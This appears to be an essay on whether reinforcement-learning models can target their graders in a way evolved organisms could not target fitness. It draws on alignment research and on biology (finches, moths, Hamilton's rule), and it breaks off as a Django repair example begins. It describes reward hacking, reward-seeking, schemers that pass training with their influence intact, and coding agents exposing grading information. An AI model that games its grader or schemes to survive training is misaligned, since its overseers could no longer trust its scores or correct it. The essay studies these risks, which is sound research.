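# Explicit graders and diffuse fitness: can a trained AI target what selects it when evolved organisms could not?

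## The question and the two selection processes it compares

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both shape behaviour according to its results. Natural selection makes an inherited trait more or less common depending on how many descendants its carriers leave. In reinforcement learning, an automated process scores what an AI model does, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Writers on AI safety have often used natural selection as a precedent for what such training might produce. The usual argument is that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, yet humans use contraception and do not pursue fitness as such, so an AI optimised for some goal need not end up pursuing that goal either. Kaj Sotala describes and disputes this argument in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*.

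One reply is that AI training could turn out differently from evolution, even though humans do not pursue fitness. On this view, animals could never aim at fitness because it is a remote and noisy consequence of what they do. In AI training, however, a program that somebody wrote scores the model many thousands of times. A capable model might learn what the program rewards and act on that knowledge. If so, the evolutionary precedent would lead us to overlook the risk that the model ends up pursuing its score instead of the work that the score was meant to measure.

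In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed the training of small language models that repair software faults. A model worked on each fault for roughly four to five minutes, and scoring the repair took another 10 to 16 seconds. The scoring rule in such work can fit on one line. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a repair scores 1 if it passes every specified unit test (a small program that checks one function of a larger one) and 0 otherwise.

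A red deer hind that drives a rival off good grazing in May receives no grade for doing so. The grazing may help her wean a calf, the calf may survive the winter, and it may or may not breed. Her reproductive success is complete only at her death, and by then it also reflects the weather, the stags and a great deal of luck. Even that final count is only one noisy sample of fitness, which is the expected contribution of a heritable variant to later generations in a given environment.

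### How selection works in each process

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which *The Selfish Machine* gives as variation in observable traits (individuals differ), differential fitness (some differences affect how many offspring they leave) and heritability (offspring resemble their parents). When all three hold, the variants that reproduce better spread, without anyone having to count offspring. Selection changes each variant's share of the population over generations, but it doesn't change the individual. A female deer whose habits reduce the number of calves she raises still has those habits when she dies, and the only trace of the loss is that her variants are slightly less common afterwards.

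Animals also learn during their lives, but natural selection affects that learning only indirectly. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope describes evolution as an outer process that searches over inner learners. Each learner starts from scratch and takes billions of learning steps before the outer process takes one, and then the learner is gone. Selection can therefore change how an animal learns, for example by changing which tastes it enjoys, but it cannot correct a particular belief or decision.

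Reinforcement learning does change the individual. A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities determined by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Because the drawing is random, one policy gives different answers to the same task, which supplies the variation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on training a model with 30 billion weights, describes the loop. The training program picks a batch of tasks and has the current policy attempt each one several times. A grader (any automated process that scores outputs in training) scores every attempt. The program then adjusts the weights once and gathers fresh attempts from the adjusted policy.

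The size and direction of the adjustment depend on how an attempt compares with its siblings. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ in a group of attempts at one task, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. The update pushes up the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and pushes down the text in the others. Suppose that four of sixteen repairs pass and score 1 while twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all sixteen pass, or all fail, every score equals the mean and the group carries no information, and for that reason the developers of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* discard such groups in one stage of their training. Lewontin's condition of differential fitness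 has an exact counterpart here.

Every piece of text in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when a repair passes, training reinforces idle steps as well as useful ones. The steps that reliably go with passing are reinforced more than the incidental ones only over many attempts.

The score is used to update the weights after an attempt has ended, and the model normally never reads it. The next attempt begins with no record of the score except whatever the update left in the weights. A model could improve a great deal over an entire training run without ever seeing a score. Anything it learns about its grader must come from the text it read before reinforcement learning began, the wording of the task, error messages and test results it encounters while working, or regularities that the updates themselves instill in it.

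Selection of this kind is frequent, and no deer goes through anything comparable in its lifetime. In its programming stage, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses 2,048 attempts for each update, sixteen at each of 128 problems, and 384 processor cores check the whole batch in about seven minutes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software-repair models, reports that each update may require 512 simultaneous attempts and describes runs of 270 and 400 updates. At that rate, 270 updates use about 138,000 scored attempts, all to train the same model.

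Developers also select among finished models, keeping some in service and dropping others. *The Selfish Machine* reports Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI development in a competitive economy will also meet Lewontin's conditions. This selection among models is slower than the updates inside a training run and has a different criterion.

### Four properties of a selection criterion

A selection criterion is whatever determines which variants or behaviours become more common. In evolution it is reproductive success, and in reinforcement learning it is the grader's score. "Clear" can refer to several properties of a criterion, and the argument about AI training depends on some of them more than others, so calling the grader's score clear and reproductive success obscure is not precise enough.

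| Property | Definition | A case that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Someone has written the criterion down, or an identifiable device computes it, whether or not the learner can see it. | A lottery has printed rules and a machine that draws the numbers, but the same ticket wins one week and loses the next, and no buyer can foresee which. |
| Consistent | The same behaviour gets the same verdict across occasions and tasks. | A deadly mushroom kills every animal that eats it. Nobody wrote the rule, and an animal new to the mushroom has no warning. |
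| Predictable | The learner can forecast the verdict before it acts, from cues available to it. | A joke delights one audience and offends another, and no rule book exists, but the comedian can look at the room first. |
| Legible | The criterion is explicit and also predictable to the learner. | It cannot occur without those two, but it can do without consistency: a posted rule may reward short answers on even dates and long answers on odd ones. |

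An explicit criterion need not be a readable rule. Instead of running tests during training, *SWE-World* (2026) uses a second trained model to predict whether a repair would pass them, and this prediction serves as the reward. The grader is fully identifiable, but the standard it applies exists only in its weights. The same is true of a reward model, a neural network trained on preference judgements to give an output a numerical score. With a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judging model applies, the list is readable but the judge's way of applying it is not.

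A single model also faces more than one grader. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* went through, in turn, automatic checks on instructions (such as a limit of 200 words), a reward model that compared pairs of answers, a judging model for questions about long documents, and test cases for programs. These graders may be inconsistent with one another even if each is consistent in its own domain.

Most importantly, an explicit criterion may be hidden from the learner. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents took shortcuts that exposed grading information. In response, the system was changed to hide each software project's history while the agent works, restore it for verification where necessary, and put network restrictions under the control of a component that the agent cannot modify. The tests remain as explicit as before. An agent can still guess at them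 from the description of the fault and its knowledge of the tests programmers usually write, and it may guess well. Concealment makes the tests less predictable, but measurement is needed to determine by how much.

### Tracking, targeting and reward hacking

A learner tracks a criterion when it forms accurate expectations of what the criterion favours, and targets the criterion when it chooses actions because of those expectations. A learner can track a criterion without targeting it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a model may reason about the mechanisms that oversee it and then ignore the grader's preferences in favour of other values, or even act against them.

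Reward-seeking is targeting applied to a grader. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The test is whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed the grader rewarded something else. The definition covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some further aim. It also allows reward-seeking to vary between situations. A model might follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training.

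Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well without doing the intended task. It differs from reward-seeking because it requires no idea of a grader. Højmark and colleagues use the example of an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which loops endlessly and crashes into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Updates strengthened the looping, which is enough to explain it. A model can also seek reward without hacking. If the tests are sound, a thoroughly reward-seeking model will do the job properly, because proper work is what passes. High reward is therefore poor evidence of reward-seeking. Much of it comes from local skill, meaning competence at one kind of task that uses no reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues concede that the line is not always sharp, because awareness of one's situation comes in degrees and a model may represent its grader under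 some concept that humans would not recognise.

### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for a difference between trained AIs and evolved organisms runs as follows.

1. An explicit, recurring device applies the selection criterion.
2. The model can predict the device's verdicts from cues available when it acts.
3. Predicting the verdicts raises the score on many different tasks.
4. Training strengthens whatever raises the score across tasks.
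5. Therefore training should favour models that target the criterion, where evolution did not favour organisms that target fitness.

Premise 1 is the easiest to grant, but granting it does not establish premise 2. The concealed tests of *LEGO-RL*, for example, satisfy premise 1 and leave premise 2 open. Premise 3 needs a small correction, because a prediction that never influences an action cannot change a score. It has to mean that predicting the verdict and acting on the prediction raises the score above what being good at the task would achieve alone. Højmark and colleagues assert something close to this when they call tracking the grader's preferences a general strategy that scores well across many environments.

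*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the most careful statement of premise 4. It describes a trained model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does and that gain influence when the actions they promote bring reward. A pattern that helps on every kind of task is therefore reinforced more widely than one that helps on a single kind. The most important case is an unfamiliar task for which the model has no ready habit but can work out which actions would score well. The update then strengthens the reasoning that identified those actions. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with the way language models learn general regularities of text instead of memorising passages, since the regularities help on more of the training data.

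Mallen and Shlegeris also give two reasons for caution. First, if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each could earn nearly all the available reward, and a general motive would add little. Second, training can strengthen only what the model happens to try, and they think many current models finish reinforcement learning without ever attempting certain reward hacks that would have earned reward. The "should favour" in the conclusion therefore describes a selection pressure, which may have no suitable variant to act on. A well-known objection, that reward shapes a model without becoming something the model aims at, also bears on this step.

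According to those who draw the contrast, premises 1 and 2 do not hold for evolution. No device computes fitness, and an animal has no cue, when it acts, to how many descendants the action will bring. Premise 3 then fails too, because there is no forecast to act on. Premise 4 holds in a modified form. Selection does strengthen what raises reproduction, but it strengthens genes that build learners.

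Sotala adds that evolution's criterion is inconsistent. In the discussion of his essay under its other title, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, he cites bacteria that are selected at one time for producing a toxin and its antidote and at another for producing neither. The equivalent for AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go, would be a reward that switched back and forth between winning and losing. A commenter replies that AlphaGo's training shifts too, since a tactic that beats weak opponents is rewarded only until the opponents learn the defence. The commenter adds that what a winning position looks like varies as much between opponents as what survival looks like varies between hazards.

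Natural selection's criterion never changes if it is described as leaving descendants, but it often reverses if it is described as a trait such as making toxin, so each side is right about one description. A constant criterion helps a learner only if the learner can apply it. The rules of Go determine who has won at the end of every game, and a program can look ahead towards that result. A bacterium has no such access to its descendants, and a deer has very little. The contrast therefore depends less on consistency than on premise 2.

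Pope's account of the two levels raises a harder difficulty because it suggests another explanation for why organisms do not want fitness. The reason may be that selection edits the genome, which has no direct way to install a particular aim in an adult brain. If so, the obscurity of fitness matters less. An explicit criterion would still have failed to produce animals that want fitness, and an unclear grader might still produce a model that targets it, because training edits the learner itself. The two explanations make different predictions about breeding and laboratory selection, where humans supply a fixed, explicit test but selection still edits the genome rather than the brain.

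### Fitness-seeking and its rivals

Reward-seeking is the most familiar of several motives that would count as targeting the criterion. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen groups these motives under the name fitness-seeking. A pattern inside a model is fit, in this sense, if the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern having influence in deployment, when the developer puts the model to use. A fitness-seeker aims at that influence or at something that closely causes it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes fitness-seeking more briefly, as misaligned motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" to mean a pattern that promotes actions it represents as leading to some result, and they make no claim about whether the network contains a mechanism structured like a motive.

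Mallen distinguishes members of the family by what they aim at. One seeks reward on the episode, that is, over the set of actions that share a reward. Another seeks the return on each single action, the sum of the rewards that follow it with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When training gives one reward at the end, as is standard for language models, the two behave identically. A third seeks deployment itself, and would give up reward on an occasion when taking it would lead the developers to withdraw the model.

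The rivals are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a training task contains a faulty test that requires the answer 5 where the specification plainly implies 6. A reward-seeker returns 5 because it expects the test to check for 5. Another model may return 5 because it has acquired the habit of matching any visible test that conflicts with the specification. Mallen classes this kind of rote pattern as reward hacking, and he calls a mixture of such narrower drives a kludge. A well-tuned kludge can score as well as any fitness-seeker. A third model, which Mallen calls a schemer, may return 5 because it has a long-term goal far beyond the task and can serve that goal only if it gets through training with its influence intact.

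A model with the motive its developers intended returns 6, perhaps with a note about the faulty test, and loses the point. Wherever a grader has flaws, a model with this aligned motive scores somewhat lower than the others, and the training updates select against the motive. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by repairing the test. They can also change the instructions, a technique called inoculation prompting. If the instructions say that passing the tests is what matters for this task, an obedient model also returns 5 and earns the same score as the others.

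## Why organisms cannot track fitness directly

A biologist can work out an organism's fitness afterwards, but the organism never receives it as a signal. Kaj Sotala gives a simple example of the calculation in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Suppose that light-coloured peppered moths in a sooty city have 300 offspring each and 1% survive to breed, which gives the moths a fitness of 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene variant for dark colouring improves camouflage and raises each offspring's chance of survival by a third of a percentage point, so its carriers have a fitness of 4. If dark moths start as half of the population, they make up almost 90% of it seven generations later.

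That is a large advantage by evolutionary standards, but no moth could detect it from her own offspring. She lays 300 eggs and leaves them before they hatch. To distinguish a survival rate of 1% from one of 1.33% by two standard errors, she would have to follow more than 8,000 offspring of each colour until they bred.

Inclusive fitness, the measure biologists use for social behaviour, has a direct part (the genes an individual passes to its offspring) and an indirect part (the help it gives to others that carry the same genes). To track its inclusive fitness, an animal would have to follow how both its daughters and its nieces fare.

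### Finches, seeds and rain

What raises fitness also depends on the environment. The best-known measurements come from Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos. The medium ground finch there eats mainly small, soft seeds, according to *Every inch a finch*, and needs a stout beak to crack hard ones. A drought in 1976 and 1977 favoured plants with large, tough seeds. *Fluctuating selection* reports that the finches' average beak depth increased by 26.1 kilodarwins, or about 2.6% a year, between 1976 and 1978.

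Then the El Niño of 1982–83 brought 1,359 millimetres of rain, ten times the previous record for a wet season. Gibbs and Grant (1987), in *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches*, found that the total mass of seeds grew about tenfold and the share of small seeds rose from 20% to more than 80%. Birds with smaller beaks now handled the food better. Average beak depth fell at 8.8 kilodarwins, or roughly 0.9% a year, and within a few years it was close to its starting value.

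Grant and Grant (2002), in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, found further reversals when they measured the island's birds every year for three decades. Selection acted on body size about once every three years, and in the medium ground finch it favoured larger size as often as smaller. Over the same period, selection repeatedly favoured large bodies in the cactus finch, which depends on different food. Most episodes were mild, shifting the average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

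The Grants could predict the next generation well, but only after measuring which birds had survived and how strongly the young resembled their parents. Their forecasts of beak change correlated with the actual changes at 0.83 over ten cases. Nobody could have predicted the birds of 2001 from those of 1973, and *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* reports that earlier beaks account for about 14% of the variation in later beaks. It suggests that the difficulty may lie in forecasting the climate, since biologists understand fairly well how seeds affect selection on beaks.

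Although a finch cannot choose its beak, it can choose what to eat and where to look, and the value of those choices depends on the same seeds. The drought of 2004–05 suggests how a learned rule such as "in a drought, go for the big seeds" could fail. *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches* recounts that medium ground finches were by then competing with large ground finches, and that the medium ground finches with large beaks did worse. A large beak had been an advantage in the first drought, but it was a handicap in the second because the birds had new competitors.

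### Which average should an organism maximise?

Even if an organism knew how many offspring each option would yield in every kind of year, it would still need to know how to combine those numbers, and the right way to do so varies.

Take two types that reproduce once a year and then die. Type A leaves 2 offspring every year. Type B leaves 4 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, and good and bad years alternate. B's arithmetic mean is (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25, which beats A's 2. But populations grow by multiplication. If type B multiplies by $m_t$ in year $t$, its average growth factor over $T$ years is the geometric mean

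$$G = (m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_T)^{1/T}$$

and for B this is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5} \approx 1.41$. After ten years each founder of type A has 1,024 descendants and each founder of type B has 32.

That result assumes that a bad year is bad for every B at once. Suppose instead that each B has its own luck, so that in any year half of them leave 4 offspring and half leave 0.5. The type then multiplies by 2.25 every year, and ten years turn one founder into about 3,325 descendants on average. B now wins easily, even though each B has the same even chance of a good or bad year as before. To tell whether its way of life was succeeding, a B would have to know whether its neighbours' bad years coincide with its own, as well as its own prospects.

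Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, proved the general result that selection favours the type with the most expected offspring in a fixed environment. When the environment varies at random, selection favours a type that accepts private risks more readily than risks that affect everyone together. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report that this difference between private and shared risks disappears in a continuous-time model in which birth and death rates do not depend on age, and generally returns when they do. They also describe laboratory experiments in which people treated the two kinds of risk differently.

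### Cosmides and Tooby's argument

In the 1990s many psychologists assumed that the mind is a general-purpose learner with little built-in content. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue from the remoteness of fitness that a mind consisting only of such a learner could not have evolved.

1. An animal that learns by trial and error needs some sign that separates success from failure.
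2. Fit behaviour differs from one domain of life to another, so no general sign of success goes with fitness in all of them.
3. The relations between acts and fitness emerge over many generations, so an individual cannot observe them within its lifetime and learn them that way.
4. A learner without any built-in guidance faces more possible actions than it could ever evaluate.
5. Our ancestors did behave well enough to leave descendants, so they must have had guidance specific to particular domains.

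They illustrate the second step with a hunter-gatherer who has somehow inferred that sex leads to offspring. If she therefore has sex at every opportunity, she will have sex with her brothers, and inbreeding reduces her fitness. If she learns to avoid sex with relatives but generalises this into avoiding them altogether, she fails to help them, which also reduces her fitness. So how she should treat a brother depends on whether she is choosing a sexual partner or sharing food.

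For the third step they use Hamilton's rule, which gives the condition under which selection favours helping a relative:

$$C < rB$$

Here $C$ is the cost to the helper and $B$ the benefit to the relative, both in units of reproduction, and $r$ is their relatedness, which is ½ for a full brother. Suppose that helping lowers a woman's reproduction by 3 units and raises her brother's by 4. Since 3 is more than half of 4, selection favours a sister who refuses. She cannot perceive this, and no later event shows her whether she helped too much or too little. She cannot rely on her family's advice either. Her loss counts for half in its effect on her brother's genes, and 1.5 is less than his gain of 4, so selection favours a brother who presses her to help. Their mother is equally related to both children and gains whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, so she will press too.

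Selection works without an observer, so over thousands of generations it can give people a disposition that roughly fits the rule. Similarly, a person can dislike the idea of sex with a sibling without having studied the effects of inbreeding.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Incest and neglect of kin are different errors, but both lower fitness, so a learner that could observe its fitness could use it to measure success in every domain. Software repair works this way. The right changes to two programs can have nothing in common, yet a test suite scores both with a 1 or a 0. A general criterion can therefore work even when the right answers vary, as long as the learner receives the score. The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, that fitness cannot be observed in time.

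Critics of massive modularity, the view that the mind consists mostly of specialised mechanisms, dispute the conclusion. The premises show that an animal needs several inborn signs of success, such as sweetness, pain and a distaste for incest, but not that it needs a separate reasoning mechanism for each, because one general learner could use them all. Cosmides and Tooby partly allow for this, since they accept general mechanisms that work together with specialised ones. Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022) reject the whole approach. In *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?*, they argue that evolutionary psychology's commitments to adaptation and computation are incompatible with taking psychological development seriously. Their objection concerns how a growing child comes to have this guidance, so it does not affect the claim that organisms cannot observe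 fitness.

Culture is a better objection to the third step. People pass on taboos and recipes, so a community can accumulate evidence that no single member could gather. Hamilton's rule limits this somewhat, because teachers have interests of their own. More importantly, the learner receives a prohibition or a recipe, and she can follow either without knowing what it does for her genes.

### Why selection favours a taste for food

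Economists have modeled the same problem and specify more exactly when an organism should want something other than descendants. Robson and Robalino compare selection to a firm's owner and the individual to its manager. The manager knows things about the daily business that the owner does not, so the owner designs a contract and leaves the decisions to the manager. In biology, the contract is a set of desires. These can reflect regularities that held for many generations, such as the benefit of a varied diet, while the individual supplies local knowledge, such as where the berries are this week.

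Their model has an animal that divides its time among several foods, each available at several places. If it looks for food $i$ at place $j$, it finds some with probability $p^i_j$. It spends a share $\pi_i$ of its time on food $i$, at a chosen place $j_i$, and its offspring arrive at the rate

$$\lambda(\pi_1 p^1_{j_1}, \pi_2 p^2_{j_2}, \dots)$$

If the probabilities had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the entire schedule, leaving the animal nothing to decide. If they change too fast for selection to keep up but the animal can observe them, it does best when its desire for the various foods is given by the function $\lambda$ and it is free to work out where to look.

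But why would it want food, when it could want offspring and learn from experience which foods produce them? Robson and Robalino answer with a small example. Option A yields 1 offspring with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. Option B has the probabilities the other way round. An animal that cares only about offspring tries each option once, commits to the one that gave more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It chooses correctly with probability

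$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and so commits to the worse option a third of the time. An animal with an inborn preference for A never makes the mistake. It expects 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for the experimenter, not counting the trials. The difference looks trivial, but over twenty generations it turns equal numbers into a majority of about four to one.

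Robson (2001) had developed the idea earlier in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, using a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. He shows that individuals can adapt quickly to any unknown distribution of outcomes, using a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities, if their desires match the rate at which each outcome produces expected offspring. He also proves a converse, that any rule that is optimal for every distribution behaves as if it contained exactly those desires. Such an animal would act like a fitness-maximiser in the conditions its desires fit, without representing fitness.

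Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask a different question: when would an organism with a desire for descendants alone be the best design? In their model an agent makes a single choice, whether to accept an option such as eating some food. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it refuses. It doesn't know these probabilities. It receives a noisy signal about each and converts both signals into estimates by one inherited rule. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of accepting has a utility of $y$. If $\delta$ is the agent's estimate of $p - q$, it accepts whenever

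$$y + \delta > 0$$

whereas the best decision is to accept whenever the true difference $p - q$ is positive. Setting $y = 0$ gives an agent that cares only about the outcome. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is the best design if the agent processes its information flawlessly and, apart from special cases, only then. With any flaw in its reasoning, the agent gains from a liking or dislike for the act itself.

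A fixed desire cannot correct errors that vary between situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent underrates the danger of hunger and so always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.10. If a steak would raise its chances by 0.06, the agent believes it would lower them by 0.04. With no liking for steak ($y = 0$), it leaves the steak. With $y = 0.10$, it eats, and the liking makes up for the false belief. Now suppose that the same agent judges hunting trips accurately. It knows that a trip would lower its chances by 0.05, but the liking for steak adds 0.10, so it goes anyway.

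Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain temptation. Suppose the agent gets moderate pleasure from eating, and discomfort from seeing a steak it has not eaten. The discomfort affects its choice when the steak is in front of it, but not its decision to hunt. Desires can then correct the agent's judgement only where it is poor. Samuelson and Swinkels also find that the agent does not need a separate desire for a step if it already understands what the step leads to. For example, an animal that enjoys sex and knows what leads to it does not need a separate taste for courtship.

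Selection could arguably have improved the beliefs instead, and Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that the problem would vanish if the agent handled each signal as its reliability deserved. They reply that desires are much easier to inherit than knowledge. Some individuals like carrots slightly more than others, and selection can work on that difference without any brain containing facts about vitamin A. Inborn knowledge of nutrition would require a brain to hold something like the thousands of pages that a summary of the subject fills. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic, but defend it as a stand-in for reasoning that is coarse compared with the variety of situations. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) makes the broader objection that Robson's scenarios ignore distinctions from other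 evolutionary theorising that would lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The models show which design selection would favour, but it takes separate evidence to show that this design evolved.

In simulations for *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. A fitness function scored the agent's whole life, and the agent learned from a reward function during that life. They tried many reward functions on simple learning agents and ranked them by the fitness the agents achieved. In one simulated world, an agent gained fitness only by satisfying its hunger, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function depended on thirst as well as hunger, and agents that learned from it did better than agents rewarded for fitness itself.

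Water mattered to the score in that world only as a precondition for eating. A learner with unlimited time would have discovered this connection from the fitness signal alone, so the extra reward helped because the learner was limited. The simulations are small, and the experimenters chose which reward functions the search could consider. Still, they add to the biological argument by showing that a proxy can outperform the criterion even when the learner receives the criterion as a signal.

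In both lines of work, the case for proxies weakens as the learner's information about the criterion improves. Samuelson and Swinkels find that an agent with a full understanding of cause and probability does strictly better if it cares only about descendants, because any liking for an act for its own sake would distort its decisions.

### Was fitness ever the target?

The argument so far assumes that organisms would have had to track fitness, which Sotala disputes. On his account, selection favours particular traits at particular times, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and likes light-coloured ones. At first, 60% of the copies of the colour gene are the light variant. The breeder breeds the moths that look light to him, and the share rises to 67.5%. Each light copy leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark copy leaves 32.5. Sotala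 finds it strange to describe this as optimising for fitness, because the breeder was selecting for lightness and the two numbers measure how much he favoured it. The same equations apply if birds remove the conspicuous moths instead.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four major definitions of fitness and argues that under each of them fitness measures the intensity of selection, which explains why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. However, philosophers have not settled how to define natural selection. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* notes that two kinds of definition have coexisted for decades, one based on differences in fitness and the other on the causal role of a trait.

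Replying to Sotala, the commenter leogao points out that the causes come in a different order in the two moth cases. The breeder could pick a colour at random and then breed moths of that colour. In the wild, the environment is what gets picked at random, and it determines which colour survives. Since the favoured colour changes whenever the conditions for survival change, the process is better described as optimising survival and reproduction than as optimising any colour.

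As further evidence, Sotala notes that selection sometimes lowers average fitness. If a few plants in a population of fruiting bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so trees spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another, put energy into wood, and produce less fruit than the bushes did. This shows that selection has no tendency to maximise a population's average output of offspring. Reproduction still mattered, though, because at each step the plants with trunks left more descendants than the plants without.

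Whether fitness was no target at all or a target out of reach, an ancestral animal did best by wanting food, mates and surviving young. The two descriptions differ over what human behaviour shows. Sotala argues that people still largely want what selection made them want, and that contraception is a poor example of a break with it. Foragers limited their families long before contraception. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He accepts that old desires can have new consequences in a new environment, but rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has moved so far from its origins that we should expect an AI's conduct to become unrecognisable in the same way.

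### Do people maximise fitness now?

Modern people are the only animals with the concept of genetic fitness, but in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argues that having the concept has not made them pursue it. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical reasoning module that serves their genes better. A fitness-maximiser would accept. It would also agree to be killed and replaced by something better at spreading its genes. Parents who love their children would presumably still love them if the children somehow gave up their genomes, so the love does not depend on the genes.

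He concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have made that change already. This is compatible with his conclusion, because a well-adjusted mixture of desires can produce nearly the same behaviour as aiming directly at fitness.

Shoshannah Tekofsky made the most direct reply. She knows people who base their major decisions on the number and quality of their children, and she thinks many other desires serve fitness indirectly. In her view, humans are mediocre maximisers whose environment has changed too quickly. Ben Pace answered that a real maximiser would have used modern reproductive technology, since a woman's body contains hundreds of thousands of eggs and a rich woman could pay others to carry as many of her children as possible. Tekofsky replied that such a woman would face a social backlash. She then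 defended her position in *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, but later marked the essay as deprecated and wrote that she no longer endorsed it.

Sperm donation is the clearest example in the discussion. The commenter TekhneMakre observes that sperm banks pay donors, whereas men who maximised fitness would pay the banks. Another commenter, Martin Randall, reported that banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, that customers do not choose many of those accepted, and that the demands on regular donors conflict with finding a partner. These facts reduce the expected gain from donating, but they hardly explain why so few men have ever considered donating to spread their genes.

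Quintin Pope accepts that people do not maximise fitness, but denies that this teaches us anything about trained AI. He argues that selection shapes only the learning process, and that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness. A brain cannot value a concept it doesn't contain, so in his view selection had no chance to favour brains that valued fitness. He adds that even a brain with the concept would have received feedback too rarely to learn from it. James Payor partly disagrees. He thinks ancestral people did have some sense of the number of their descendants or the power of their family, and he counts some of these ideas among his own values. Pope replies that such ideas are close to fitness but not the same, and that people do value them more than fitness itself.

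Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that the history of selection doesn't determine what a perfect fitness-maximiser would pursue. That history is equally consistent with counting genomes and with counting copies of an organism's information in any material, because no ancestor ever met a case in which the two criteria gave different results. A grader's past verdicts can leave the same kind of ambiguity, but one can run the grader itself on a new case.

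### Obstacles in the criterion and in the organism

One can sort these obstacles by imagining what would remove them. Suppose a red deer hind had a meter that showed, after each thing she did, how much it had changed her expected genetic contribution. The meter would remove the delay and account for the weather, her neighbours' luck and her relatives' conflicting interests. She could learn to raise the reading as she learns where the grass is good, without any concept of a gene. These obstacles therefore come from the criterion, or more exactly from the lack of anything that computes it for her. The problem of small samples comes partly from the criterion, because differences in fitness are slight, and partly from the animal, because she has few offspring from which to detect them.

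Without the meter but with a biologist's education, she would know what fitness is and still could not tell whether driving a rival off the grazing in May had raised it. Fitness is too remote for animals in natural conditions to track directly, however intelligent they are. Organisms are also limited by a missing concept of fitness, coarse reasoning, and the resources a larger brain requires. A comment on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* illustrates the last limit with a dragonfly, whose brain is too small to represent fitness. A brain large enough would need more space and energy than a dragonfly's way of life allows.

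Unlike the deer, the man who could donate sperm has the concept of fitness, and he can fairly easily predict how donating would affect his number of descendants. He can track fitness here, but he seldom targets it, because the desires that move him evolved before sperm donation existed and selection has had only a few generations to change them.

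## How explicit, consistent and predictable graders are

AI training has something like the meter that the red deer lacked. A grader computes a number for each attempt soon after it ends, although the training program receives that number and the model normally doesn't. Premise 1, that an explicit and recurring device applies the criterion, therefore seems well supported. Premise 2, that the model can predict the device's scores from cues it has when it acts, depends on how each kind of grader works and how it goes wrong.

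### One repair under three graders

Django is a toolkit for building websites in Python. One of its date fields crashed when it received a year outside the possible range, and the bug report later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair problems from public software projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the project's programmers fixed it, and has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

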